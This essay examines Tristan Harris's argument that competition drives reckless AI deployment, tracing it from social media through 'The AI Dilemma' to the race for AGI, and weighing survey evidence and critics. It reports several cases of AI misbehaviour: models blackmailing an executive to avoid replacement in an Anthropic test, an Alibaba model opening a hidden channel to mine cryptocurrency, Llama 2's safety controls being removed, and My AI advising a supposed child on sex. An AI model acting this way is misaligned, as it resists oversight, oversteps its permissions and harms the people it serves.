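# Tristan Harris on the race among AI companies

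## How Harris came to argue from incentives, 2013 to 2022

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the effects of digital products on their users. Since 2023, when he and his co-founder Aza Raskin gave a talk titled "The AI Dilemma", he has argued that competition pushes AI companies to release powerful systems recklessly, whatever their leaders intend. He first developed this argument about social media, over roughly the previous decade, and he still cites social media as the evidence for it.

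Harris studied computer science at Stanford University, where he took a class at the Persuasive Technology Lab on how software can change people's behaviour. In 2007 he launched Apture, a start-up whose software let readers look something up without leaving a web page. Google bought Apture in 2011, and Harris joined the team behind Gmail. In February 2013 he sent some colleagues a slide deck about users' attention. It spread through the company, and a Google executive gave him a post studying the ethics of design. He left at the end of 2015 to start Time Well Spent, a campaign that later became the Center for Humane Technology. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary featuring him and other former technology employees, brought his case to a much wider public.

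### Who pays, and for what

Harris (2017), in *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk to Stanford students, traced the argument to his own company, Apture. He had raised $4 million and recruited a team of 12 on the promise of helping people learn things on the internet, and he believed in it. But Apture won The Economist as a customer by promising that readers would spend more time on the magazine's website, and the company's survival depended on that figure rather than on how much people learned. As chief executive, responsible for other people's livelihoods, Harris could not admit the gap between the promise he believed in and what he was selling. He saw it only after he and some fellow founders formed a confidential group, Doubt Club, where they could say such things safely.

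He came away from this with a habit of asking who pays whom, and for what. He told the students that Mark Zuckerberg faced the same dilemma with far more money at stake. Facebook's mission was to make the world more open and connected, but its share price depended on how much attention it captured.

Harris tells a similar story about Instagram, whose founders he knew from Stanford. Kevin Systrom wanted people to share small moments, and early on he posted things like a photograph of his bicycle ride to a bakery, Harris recalled in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), a podcast interview. Then the app began to display how many followers each person had. A designer could defend the change as a way for people with shared interests to find each other, but it also gave everyone a reason to come back each day and check the number.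 Harris says such features survive because of that second effect.

These are one man's recollections of his own firm and his friends' firm, but another insider tells much the same story. Rosenstein (2026) writes in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* that he helped create Facebook's "like" button to connect friends, and that it became a tool for capturing attention because addiction is more profitable than connection. He also appears in *The Social Dilemma*, so he is hardly an independent witness, but he worked on the button himself.

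The incentive argument is that a system's rewards predict its results better than the intentions of the people in it. Applied to social media, the argument is that a platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people look at it. People have limited attention, so one platform's gain is largely another's loss. Some features hold attention by exploiting human weaknesses, and a company that refuses to use them loses users' attention to companies that do. All the companies therefore end up using these features, which causes addiction, distraction and polarisation that nobody intended.

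In the slide deck *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users’ Attention*, Harris (2013) described five psychological weaknesses, including the fear of missing out and the pull of unpredictable rewards, which keeps gamblers at slot machines. He wrote that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses and cannot stop without sacrificing growth. He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it.

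Harris's remedy changed more than his diagnosis. In 2013 he thought Google could lead, because it set the standards for millions of people and made its money by answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. When a student asked in 2017 how anyone could persuade Snapchat to drop a feature that kept teenagers hooked, he replied that nobody could, and that one had to "go up a level", to the makers of phones and operating systems or to governments. In June 2019 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had tried to change Google from inside and failed, because companies lack the right incentive, and that only outside pressure had ever made them change. This shift follows from the incentive argument, because if competition causes the problem, appealing to a single competitor won't solve it.

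### The race to the bottom of the brain stem

A race to the bottom is competition in which each rival lowers its standards because the others may, leaving all of them worse off. Harris calls his version the "race to the bottom of the brain stem". The brain stem is one of the oldest parts of the brain, and he uses the term loosely to mean impulse as opposed to reflection. He described the stages of this race to the Senate committee. Companies begin with slot-machine tricks, such as pulling down a screen to refresh it, and with endless scrolling, which removes natural stopping points. When every rival has those, they add counts of followers and likes, which hook people on getting attention from each other. After that, they compete on algorithms that predict what will keep each person watching.

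His simplest example is autoplay, which he described in an April 2017 TED talk, transcribed by Amara as *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*. YouTube starts playing the next video automatically and gains a little of people's time. Netflix sees its share shrinking and does the same with the next episode, and Facebook then has to autoplay the videos in its newsfeed. Outrage spreads for a similar reason. If an angry feed holds people longer than a calm one, the angry feed wins even if no employee chooses it.

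Harris concludes from this that incentives show where a new technology will probably go, while people talk as if it could go in any direction. He cites a maxim from Charlie Munger, the business partner of the investor Warren Buffett, which by his own account he repeats in every interview. On the podcast Making Sense (2026), he gave it as "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." Taken literally, the maxim is too strong, because an outcome also depends on what the law allows, what customers will put up with and whether rivals can make a deal. Harris concedes some of this when he says that he could foresee the direction but not every detail.

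### Two platforms: an illustration

A small game shows why good intentions may not help. The game and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Harris. Two platforms, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or maximise attention, and the numbers are their profits.

| | B restrains | B maximises |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A maximises** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

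If A expects B to restrain itself, A can expect to earn 3 by doing the same and 4 by maximising, so it maximises. If A expects B to maximise, it can expect to earn 0 by restraining itself and 1 by maximising, so it still maximises. B reasons the same way. Each does better by maximising whatever the other does, so they finish with 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each from joint restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

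Even if both chief executives are well-meaning and each counts a clear conscience as worth an extra half point, A still maximises, because doing so scores 4 rather than 3.5, or 1 rather than 0.5. Conscience changes the choice only when it is worth more than a full point. Even then, a scrupulous firm facing an unscrupulous one earns 0, and its investors may not tolerate that for long.

Several things could change the result:

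- A binding rule that forbids maximising leaves both firms at 3. Each gains from a law it would never have followed alone, so a company can sincerely ask for regulation while doing the very thing it wants regulated.
- A penalty works if it exceeds 1. Then maximising pays less than 3 against a restrained rival and less than 0 against an unrestrained one. A smaller fine is just a cost of business.
- Customers can do the same job. If enough of them leave a lone maximiser for its restrained rival that each firm earns 2, restraint becomes the better choice in both cases (3 against 2, and 2 against 1).

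The table also assumes that the firms choose only once, whereas real platforms choose again every year. If each firm restrains itself until the other cheats and then maximises permanently, cheating gains one point now and loses two in every later round. A firm therefore does better by not cheating if it values next year's profit at more than a third of this year's. This kind of truce depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing, and it gets harder to maintain as more firms join. Harris's argument is strongest where there are many rivals, where they can't see what the others are doing, or where they put little value on future profit.

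A recent court case has several of these elements. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children. Meta will cap children's daily time on the apps, stop push notifications during school hours and limit the display of like counts, according to the Associated Press report *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. According to AP's summary of the deal (2026), the child-safety reforms are tied to similar action by TikTok and YouTube, which is the sort of clause a company would want if it feared being the only one to restrain itself.

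Customers who want to reward restraint need to know which platform is safer. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes an ongoing survey that would ask American teenagers about harms on each platform. The aim is for companies to compete on the results, as carmakers do on safety ratings.

### Did the predictions come true?

Harris's standing as a forecaster of AI rests partly on his record with social media. He made sweeping claims about that record on the Making Sense podcast, saying that everything he and his colleagues predicted had happened, and that social media's "baby AI" was enough to create the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetimes.

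When Harris told the Senate in 2019 that high depressive symptoms among teenage girls had risen 170 per cent, he was citing figures for 2010 to 2017, not making a prediction. He told The Diary Of A CEO that by 2013 he could already see an addicted, distracted, lonely and polarised society coming. In his 2013 deck, he warned of addiction, distraction and weakened relationships, but did not mention polarisation or depression.

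He correctly predicted that features that hold attention would spread from platform to platform. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) present evidence in *Digital addiction* that social media users show signs of addiction. The Meta settlement also suggests he was right, though it ended the trial after about a week, without a verdict.

The harm to teenagers is much more disputed. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, believes social media is one of the two leading drivers of the crisis in teenage mental health. His co-author Jeff Hancock thinks it is one factor among many and also has benefits. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) calls the research behind Haidt's case shaky and often contradictory.

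Studies that measure time spent on social media offer little support for Harris. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, pooled 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and found only a very weak link between hours of use and anxiety or depression. Pedro (2026), in *Social media and young people’s mental health*, describes a Swedish team that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. After allowing for how the participants already differed when the study began, the team found that heavier users were no more likely than lighter ones to have poor mental health later.

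Studies of how teenagers use the platforms find more. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year American study of over 11,000 adolescents in which compulsive use and depressive symptoms appeared to feed each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls. The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety. Laws (2026), in *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens*, reports on a Norwegian survey of more than 4,000 teenagers, with an average age of 14. Comparing oneself with others online accounted for 20 to 26 per cent of the variation in their symptoms of depression and two anxiety disorders. That correlation doesn't show whether comparison makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers compare themselves more. Still, Harris described both compulsion and comparison to the Senate when he talked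 about slot-machine rewards and follower counts, and the evidence fits that mechanism better than it fits his claim about a whole generation.

Harris also had some evidence for the mechanism behind polarisation. He cited a finding that each word of moral outrage added to a tweet raised its rate of sharing by 17 per cent, though this does not establish that readers become more partisan. *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (Lloyd, 2026) covers a lecture in which Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University, compares social media to a funhouse mirror that distorts society's reflection. In Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the interviewer asks Van Bavel whether platforms feed an appetite for conflict or manufacture conflict for profit, and he answers that they do both. People evolved to cooperate within groups and rally against outsiders long before advertising existed.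 Harris can accept this, since his account of outrage always depended on people's readiness to share it. But the incentive then explains only why platforms amplify division, and leaves open how much division there would have been without them.

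## The AI Dilemma and the "race to onboard humanity", 2023

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people inside the major AI labs began calling Harris, he told the podcaster Chris Williamson in an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. The callers worried about how quickly their companies were putting the technology into public use, according to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). Harris and Raskin interviewed about 100 leading people in AI in January, Harris said on Making Sense, also transcribed by The Singju Post. They turned what they heard into a slide presentation. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) says they showed it to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

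The best-known recording, Harris and Raskin's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), dates from 9 March, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. In it Harris compared the calls from AI lab staff to hearing from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944 that the world was about to change and that the people changing it were not doing so safely. He did not name the callers, so outsiders can't tell how typical they were of the labs' staff.

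### Three rules and an aeroplane

The talk starts from what Harris and Raskin call three rules of technology. Inventing a technology creates a new class of responsibilities. If the technology confers power, it starts a race. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.

Raskin illustrated the first rule with privacy. Nobody needed a legal right to it until mass-produced cameras went on sale, and the American jurist Louis Brandeis then had to devise one. Raskin saw a similar gap opening in 2023. Researchers had used AI to reconstruct, from brain scans alone, the pictures people were looking at, and no law protected what a person was thinking.

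The other two rules state the incentive argument in general form and describe the same trap as the game between two platforms. But the result of that game depended on conditions, such as there being no binding rule and no customers who punish the worse firm. The third rule omits these conditions, so it presents a likely outcome as certain.

Harris and Raskin used social media as evidence for the rules. They called it humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software was already choosing what each person saw, and said that humanity had lost. The second contact was with generative models, which produce text, images and sound. They wanted action before society came to depend on these models, because social media had become very hard to regulate once teenagers' friendships, journalism and elections depended on it.

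Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises media panics about technology, attacked this step in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You With Misinformation*. She wrote that the talk presents causation as fact and blames algorithms for harms that have many causes. Harris said that simple recommendation software had been enough to "break humanity", and he listed damage from doom scrolling to the breakdown of democracy. Weiss-Blatt has a point, because the research on compulsive use and on outrage supports only part of that list. But the argument about timing depends only on regulation getting harder once people rely on a product, and Meta did not agree to limit children's like counts until August 2026.

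Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. He asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing with everyone on board. He said companies were in a "for-profit race to onboard humanity onto that plane from every angle", meaning that they were rushing to put AI into everyone's hands before anyone knew whether it was safe. He also objected that five people at five companies were making the decision for everybody else.

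Large models are hard to test before release because they acquire abilities that nobody planned. Harris said that ChatGPT, by then used by over 100 million people, was better at research chemistry than many systems trained specifically for it. Raskin added that people discovered this only after its release. He and Harris called such models "golems", after the clay figures of Jewish folklore that come to life.

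Weiss-Blatt complained that this turned AI into a monster, much as *The Social Dilemma* had used actors to play the algorithms. Harris had said in the talk that he was not claiming the models had minds or goals. But Raskin also joked that an AI taught to fish would fish all the fish to extinction, so the audience could understandably have missed the caveat. The chemistry example holds up even if the models have no minds or goals, because a company can't test for a dangerous ability that it doesn't know to look for, and it will find less if it takes less time.

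### The race to deploy

According to the talk, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram took two and a half, and ChatGPT took two months. On its own, this comparison reflects the public's appetite more than OpenAI's carelessness. Other companies' next moves are better evidence of a race. About a week before the talk, Microsoft began putting its Bing chatbot into the taskbar of Windows 11, and Harris said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the pace of deployment as frantic.

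At about the same time, Snapchat, which is popular with teenagers, added a chatbot called My AI to its app. Harris said it did so because it would otherwise lose to companies that offered one. On the day of the talk, Raskin tested My AI by posing as a 13-year-old. He told it that an adult 18 years older, whom the child had met on Snapchat, was planning a romantic trip for the two of them. The chatbot responded warmly and then gave advice about sex, when it should have recognised grooming. This was a single conversation that a campaigner chose to show, but Raskin needed only a few messages to find a failure that any test with child users in mind should have caught.

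My AI also stayed at the top of the user's friends list and was available to talk after human friends had gone to bed. Harris and Raskin took this as an early sign of a "race to intimacy". They predicted that chatbot companies would compete to be the one each person confides in, as social media companies had competed for people's time, because that position would be so valuable. This was still mostly a forecast in March 2023, though they pointed to Replika, whose chatbots serve as friends. They also imagined a system called AlphaPersuade, in which two copies of an AI would each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to speak well of it. By playing millions of rounds against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo program had done with the board game Go, the system would become more persuasive than any human. Raskin said that existing technology made this possible, but he did not claim that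 anyone had built it.

Harris also said that 30 people were working to make AI more powerful for every one working on safety. He did not explain who had counted or how, and the figure is hard to check because some research serves both purposes. He had better grounds for saying that cutting-edge work had moved from universities to the few companies that could afford billion-dollar computing clusters, so that many of the researchers who might slow a release work for a company in the race.

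Later that month Harris and Raskin made their argument to Lester Holt of NBC Nightly News, and NBC News published a written report, *The tech watchdog that raised alarms about social media is warning about AI*. Harris told Holt that ChatGPT's launch was like a starting gun, and that other companies then felt they had to deploy or lose to Microsoft. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," he said, because companies can't move that quickly and also get it right. When Holt asked whether the companies could police themselves, Harris said they could not.

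When NBC News asked the companies for a response, Microsoft said that AI could help solve some of humanity's biggest problems and that it was important to make the tools available with guardrails. Google said it was committed to responsible development, including rigorous testing and ethics reviews. Both companies defended themselves against a charge of carelessness, but neither addressed Harris's argument that a company with good guardrails will be under pressure to lower them when a rival ships first.

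### Half of AI researchers?

The extinction statistic, which is important to the talk's argument, comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The survey went to about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent. Many questions went only to random subsets of participants to keep the questionnaire short, so only some of the 738 answered the question Harris cited.

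Respondents to that question estimated how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI in the future, and that this failure would cause human extinction or an equally lasting and serious loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, so at least half of them gave 10 per cent or more. Harris therefore had the number right, but he left out disempowerment, in which people might survive but permanently lose control of their future. He also attributed the answers to "AI researchers" in general rather than to the respondents to one question.

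He had also picked the higher of two figures. AI Impacts asked another subset a broader question, about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and the median there was only 5 per cent. The two answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is just one way AI could cause extinction, and a part can't be more probable than the whole. AI Impacts suggests that the subsets may have differed by chance, or that people may find a specific story more believable than a vague one. A third question asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. In response, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, while 25 per cent gave it no chance. NBC's version of the statistic, that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, matches this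 question well.

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in 2023, writing to about 20,000 researchers and hearing from 2,778, or 15 per cent. The broad question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very large numbers, which pulled up the mean. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. "Half" is therefore at the top of the range, and "two-fifths to a half" would have been fairer. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

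Critics have also questioned who answers such surveys. Weiss-Blatt (2023) said the talk frightened people with "dubious survey stats". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the later survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey drew on six publication venues, none of them devoted to AI ethics. Mitchell had ignored her invitation to take part, and she suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the median answer before the event fell between 40 and 60 per cent.

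Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result did not come from worried enthusiasts. But the figure seems less solid for the same reason, because people who have barely considered a question may write 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace says that the answers are rough estimates and not reliable forecasts. The aeroplane comparison makes the survey seem better grounded than it is, because aircraft engineers can draw on crash records and test data.

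Researchers give a different impression when asked what worries them most. A team at University College London put that open question to more than 4,000 of them, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey's response rate was 4 per cent, according to AI Impacts. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation.

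Researchers have since moved closer to Harris's view of what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some lab staff now give their own risk estimates in public. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that figure after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Such statements show that some people inside the labs are worried, as Harris said in 2023, but not how many.

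### Slower deployment, with research at full speed

Harris and Raskin opened the talk with human extinction, but they asked only that companies slow down the public deployment of large language models. "This is not about stopping the research," Harris said. He argued that society should presume a model unsafe until its makers have shown otherwise, as it does with new drugs and aircraft. Raskin relayed two further proposals, that companies should know who their customers are before giving them a new model and that they should be liable for damage if a model leaks. Harris wanted the labs to negotiate an agreement because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. He cited the nuclear test ban as a precedent.

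Slower deployment would help with the dangers the talk spent most time on, such as My AI's advice to children or scams that use a cloned voice. It would do much less to prevent extinction, because a lab could lose control of a model it had never released. Raskin told the audience that a superhuman AI escaping control was a real concern but not the subject of the talk, so the aeroplane statistic, which is about extinction, was used to support a case about other dangers. Slower deployment also has a problem that follows from the incentive argument. Labs need money for those billion-dollar clusters, and a lab that sells less to the public may not be able to keep its research at full speed.

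In March 2023 Harris supported a stronger measure, an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause their work for six months. Signatories included Elon Musk, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder who had introduced the talk. TIME credits Harris with releasing the letter, although it came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. No lab paused. TIME reported that this hardly surprised Harris, who hoped the letter had at least made the labs think.

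Harris anticipated the objection that America would lose to China if it slowed down. He argued that America would lose by deploying AI recklessly, because this would divide its society further, as social media had. The Chinese government considered chatbots unsafe and was not releasing them to its public. Raskin said China was also a fast follower that learned from openly available American models, and Harris added that US export controls were already holding it back. America could therefore research as fast as it liked, release less and keep its lead.

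The point about open models is the most convincing part of this argument. Anyone with a model's weights, the parameters that determine its behavior, can run it and build on it, so a Chinese lab benefits from an open model immediately. It gains much less from a chatbot available only through a website, and most of what Harris wanted to slow down was of that kind. Beijing's caution was weaker support for the argument. Raskin attributed it to the government's fear of what a chatbot might say about Tiananmen Square, and better censorship could remove that fear without making the models safer.

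Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also made their case in the New York Times that March, in an essay whose title played on the choice between a blue pill and a red pill in the film *The Matrix*. AI Impacts lists the essay among the publications that cited its survey. Harari had already influenced the talk, in which Raskin quoted his remark that AI is to the virtual and symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Laws, religions and nations all depend on language, so a machine that can persuade people could affect all of them. This led Raskin to the talk's boldest prediction, that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which whoever had more computing power would win. He did not explain how to tell whether the prediction had come true. Boing Boing (2023) recommended the talk but found many of its moments alarmist.

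By 11 May the recording had 1.6 million views on YouTube, and some critics began to question its makers' motives. Weiss-Blatt called it "Panic-as-a-Business" and said it distracted people from the real issues. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* argued that Harris had been alarmist before. In *The Social Dilemma* he had said that nobody worried about the bicycle the way people worry about social media, although people had in fact done so.

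Questions about Harris's incentives are fair, since a non-profit that lives on donations gains from an alarmed public. That is a reason to check his claims, as with the survey, but not to reject them. As for the criticism that the talk was a distraction, Harris had told the audience that it was not about bias, deepfakes or lost jobs. Raskin argued that tackling such problems one at a time is a game of whack-a-mole while the race that produces them goes on. He also answered the comparison with bicycles by saying that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", but AI can help to make stronger AI. His examples were models that generated their own training data and one that made a quarter of the code it worked on 2.5 times faster.

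### Meta and open weights

The talk's example of an irreversible release was a language model that Meta had put out 13 days earlier. Meta meant it for researchers and asked applicants to fill in a form, which Raskin called perfunctory. Within days, someone leaked the model on 4chan, a lightly moderated message board. In July 2023, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, free to the public.

Harris confronted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about this on 13 September, at a closed meeting in the US Senate. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023) lists Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the other attendees. According to Press Herald, Harris told the room that his team had easily removed Llama 2's safety controls and that the model had then given out dangerous information. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could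 find the same information on the internet. He told reporters that openness "democratizes access" to AI and levels the playing field, according to Fortune (2023).

The exchange didn't address how much more a model helps a malicious person than a search engine does, which is the most important question for this kind of risk. If a model adds little, as Zuckerberg implied, removing the controls does little harm. But the answer can change with each more capable model, and a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta also had a commercial reason to release its models openly, since a free model could undercut what its competitors OpenAI and Google sell. This fits Harris's account of the race, and Fortune observed that the executives' recommendations to the Senate largely matched their companies' interests.

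## From a race to deploy to a race for AGI and with China, 2024 to 2025

In 2023 Harris described companies racing for users. The race to deploy was still his subject when he later gave a version of "The AI Dilemma" at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event, according to Omoro's *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*. By November 2025, he regarded users as a means to something bigger, telling The Diary Of A CEO that the companies were "not racing to provide a chatbot" but to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do.

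### Why AGI looks like the only prize that matters

Harris argues that an advance in general intelligence would speed up every field at once, because people do all science and engineering by thinking, whereas an advance in rocketry does little for medicine. He says whoever owned AGI could replace paid workers, plan military campaigns, beat the stock market and break into rivals' computers.

AI research is mental work too. In Harris's example, a lab with AGI could replace its few thousand researchers with 100 million copies of an AI researcher. The copies would design better AI, which would then do better research. Harris says the labs are really competing to reach this loop, called recursive self-improvement. They work so hard on programming because a lab that automates programmers is well on the way to automating its own research. He said AI already wrote 70 to 90 per cent of the code at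 the leading labs.

If the loop runs fast enough, a small lead grows until nobody can catch up, and the winner takes all. Each leader also fears that someone with worse values will win and leave him, in Harris's words, "forever a slave to their future".

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab values winning at $10 trillion. A shortcut that raises its chance of winning by one percentage point is then worth $100 billion to it, more than almost any lawsuit would cost. Only a very large security risk would outweigh that. Job losses and higher energy prices hardly affect its decision, because other people bear them.

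The weakest step in the argument is that the winner takes all. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, since other countries could keep up with gradual growth. But Harris does not need this step to be true, because he presents it as what the people spending the money believe, and their belief is enough to start a race.

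Harris's evidence for what AI company leaders believe is mostly second-hand. On The Diary Of A CEO, he described an unnamed co-founder of a leading AI company who said he would go ahead given an 80 per cent chance of utopia and a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies. The host had heard almost the same story from a friend, possibly about the same man.

In GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer objected that AGI seemed a very distant goal for companies worrying about their next round of funding. Harris replied that the short-term goal serves the long-term one. An impressive model attracts users, and users attract investors. The lab spends the money on chips and talent, collects training data from the users, and uses all of it to train the next model. The race to deploy therefore continued as a way to fund the race to AGI.

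### The TED talk

Harris's argument was changing when he spoke at the TED conference in April 2025, as two versions of the talk show. In the talk as he delivered it, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2025), he said that companies were in a "race to rollout" because shortcuts bring market dominance, which brings in money. *The Narrow Path* (2025), his organisation's edited text of the talk, describes them in the same passage as racing "to get to AGI first".

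Harris borrowed an image from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who compares advanced AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had about 50 scientists of Nobel Prize calibre for about five years, by Harris's estimate. AI might supply a million who never slept. He then asked who would hold that much power, and described two answers:

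- "Let it rip" means giving AI to everyone, with open models and little regulation. Every laboratory and every poor country gets the benefits, but so does every fraudster, hacker and would-be maker of biological weapons. Harris thinks the probable result is chaos.
- "Lock it down" means leaving AI to a few regulated companies or to the state. This prevents some of the chaos, but it gives a handful of people unprecedented wealth and power and makes mass surveillance easy. He calls the probable result dystopia.

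Harris wanted a "narrow path" between them, on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level. As first steps, he proposed making developers liable for harm their products cause, restricting AI companions for children, and protecting whistleblowers, some of whom had given up millions of dollars in stock options to speak out. He also wanted limits on surveillance.

These are sensible responses to a race for users. A company that has to pay for harm to a child has a reason to test its chatbot before release. But most of these measures do much less about a race for AGI. A lab that values one percentage point at $100 billion will treat most damages as a cost of business, and no court can award damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Whistleblower protection is the exception, because whistleblowers could reveal what a lab is doing before it releases anything. By November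 Harris was also asking for compulsory safety tests, government insight into labs before they reach recursive self-improvement, and an agreement between the leading powers.

### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The release cast doubt on Harris and Raskin's 2023 argument that America could research at full speed, release less and stay ahead while export controls on chips held China back. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, discussed the release with Harris in December 2025 on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. She said DeepSeek's training costs were at least ten times lower than some American labs', though she called the figures murky.

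Harris told the TED audience that DeepSeek had succeeded partly by neglecting safety. The edited text adds that its model was the most permissive about helping people make biological weapons. That is a good reason to worry about the model, but it does not explain why the model was so capable. Xu gives a better explanation, which is that DeepSeek had fewer chips and so put its effort into efficiency.

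Harris later called DeepSeek's release a kind of "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed America in 1957. In July 2025, three months after he told TED that the race was "insane", the White House made winning it federal policy. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* described a contest for global dominance in AI and proposed removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and encouraging open-weight models. It also supported research on understanding and controlling AI, but most of the plan falls under what Harris calls "let it rip".

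### "China will build it"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a leading advocate of the United States developing AI quickly. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He therefore thinks democracies have to build it before authoritarian states do. He has also argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make the technology safe.

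The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used a similar argument in late 2025 against a call to prohibit superintelligence. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It said that stopping only in America would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

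Harris thinks the meaning of "AI" changes partway through this argument. People hear the evidence that nobody can reliably control advanced AI, and they agree that it would be wise to slow down. Then they worry that China will build it, but now they are imagining a controllable AI that will do what Beijing wants, which nobody has. China would be building the same uncontrollable system as America, and the Chinese Communist Party values control above almost everything.

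His main evidence is a test by Anthropic. By his account, models read a fictional company's emails and learned that the company planned to replace them and that an executive was having an affair. He says leading companies' models then resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. On Making Sense in April 2026, he said people in the White House dismissed such results, saying the testers had coaxed the models. He answered with a case that involved no such test. He said Alibaba's security team had noticed strange network traffic and traced it to a model in training, which had opened a hidden channel to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency. If his account is right, Chinese labs have the same problem as American ones.

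Harris's reply works well against anyone who wants to win a race to superintelligence and has no plan for controlling it. It works less well against Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead partly to develop control. But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down, and a leader who believes that the winner takes all will be reluctant to do so. The reply also doesn't cover weaker systems. AI can be reliable enough to find holes in an enemy's software without being AGI, and Harris agreed with Bremmer that America should match China in industry and in military uses.

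Harris repeats his 2023 argument that winning the race can weaken the winner, as social media weakened America. The argument is a reasonable warning about careless deployment, but it would not reassure a general who expects AGI to decide the next war.

### Is China racing for AGI?

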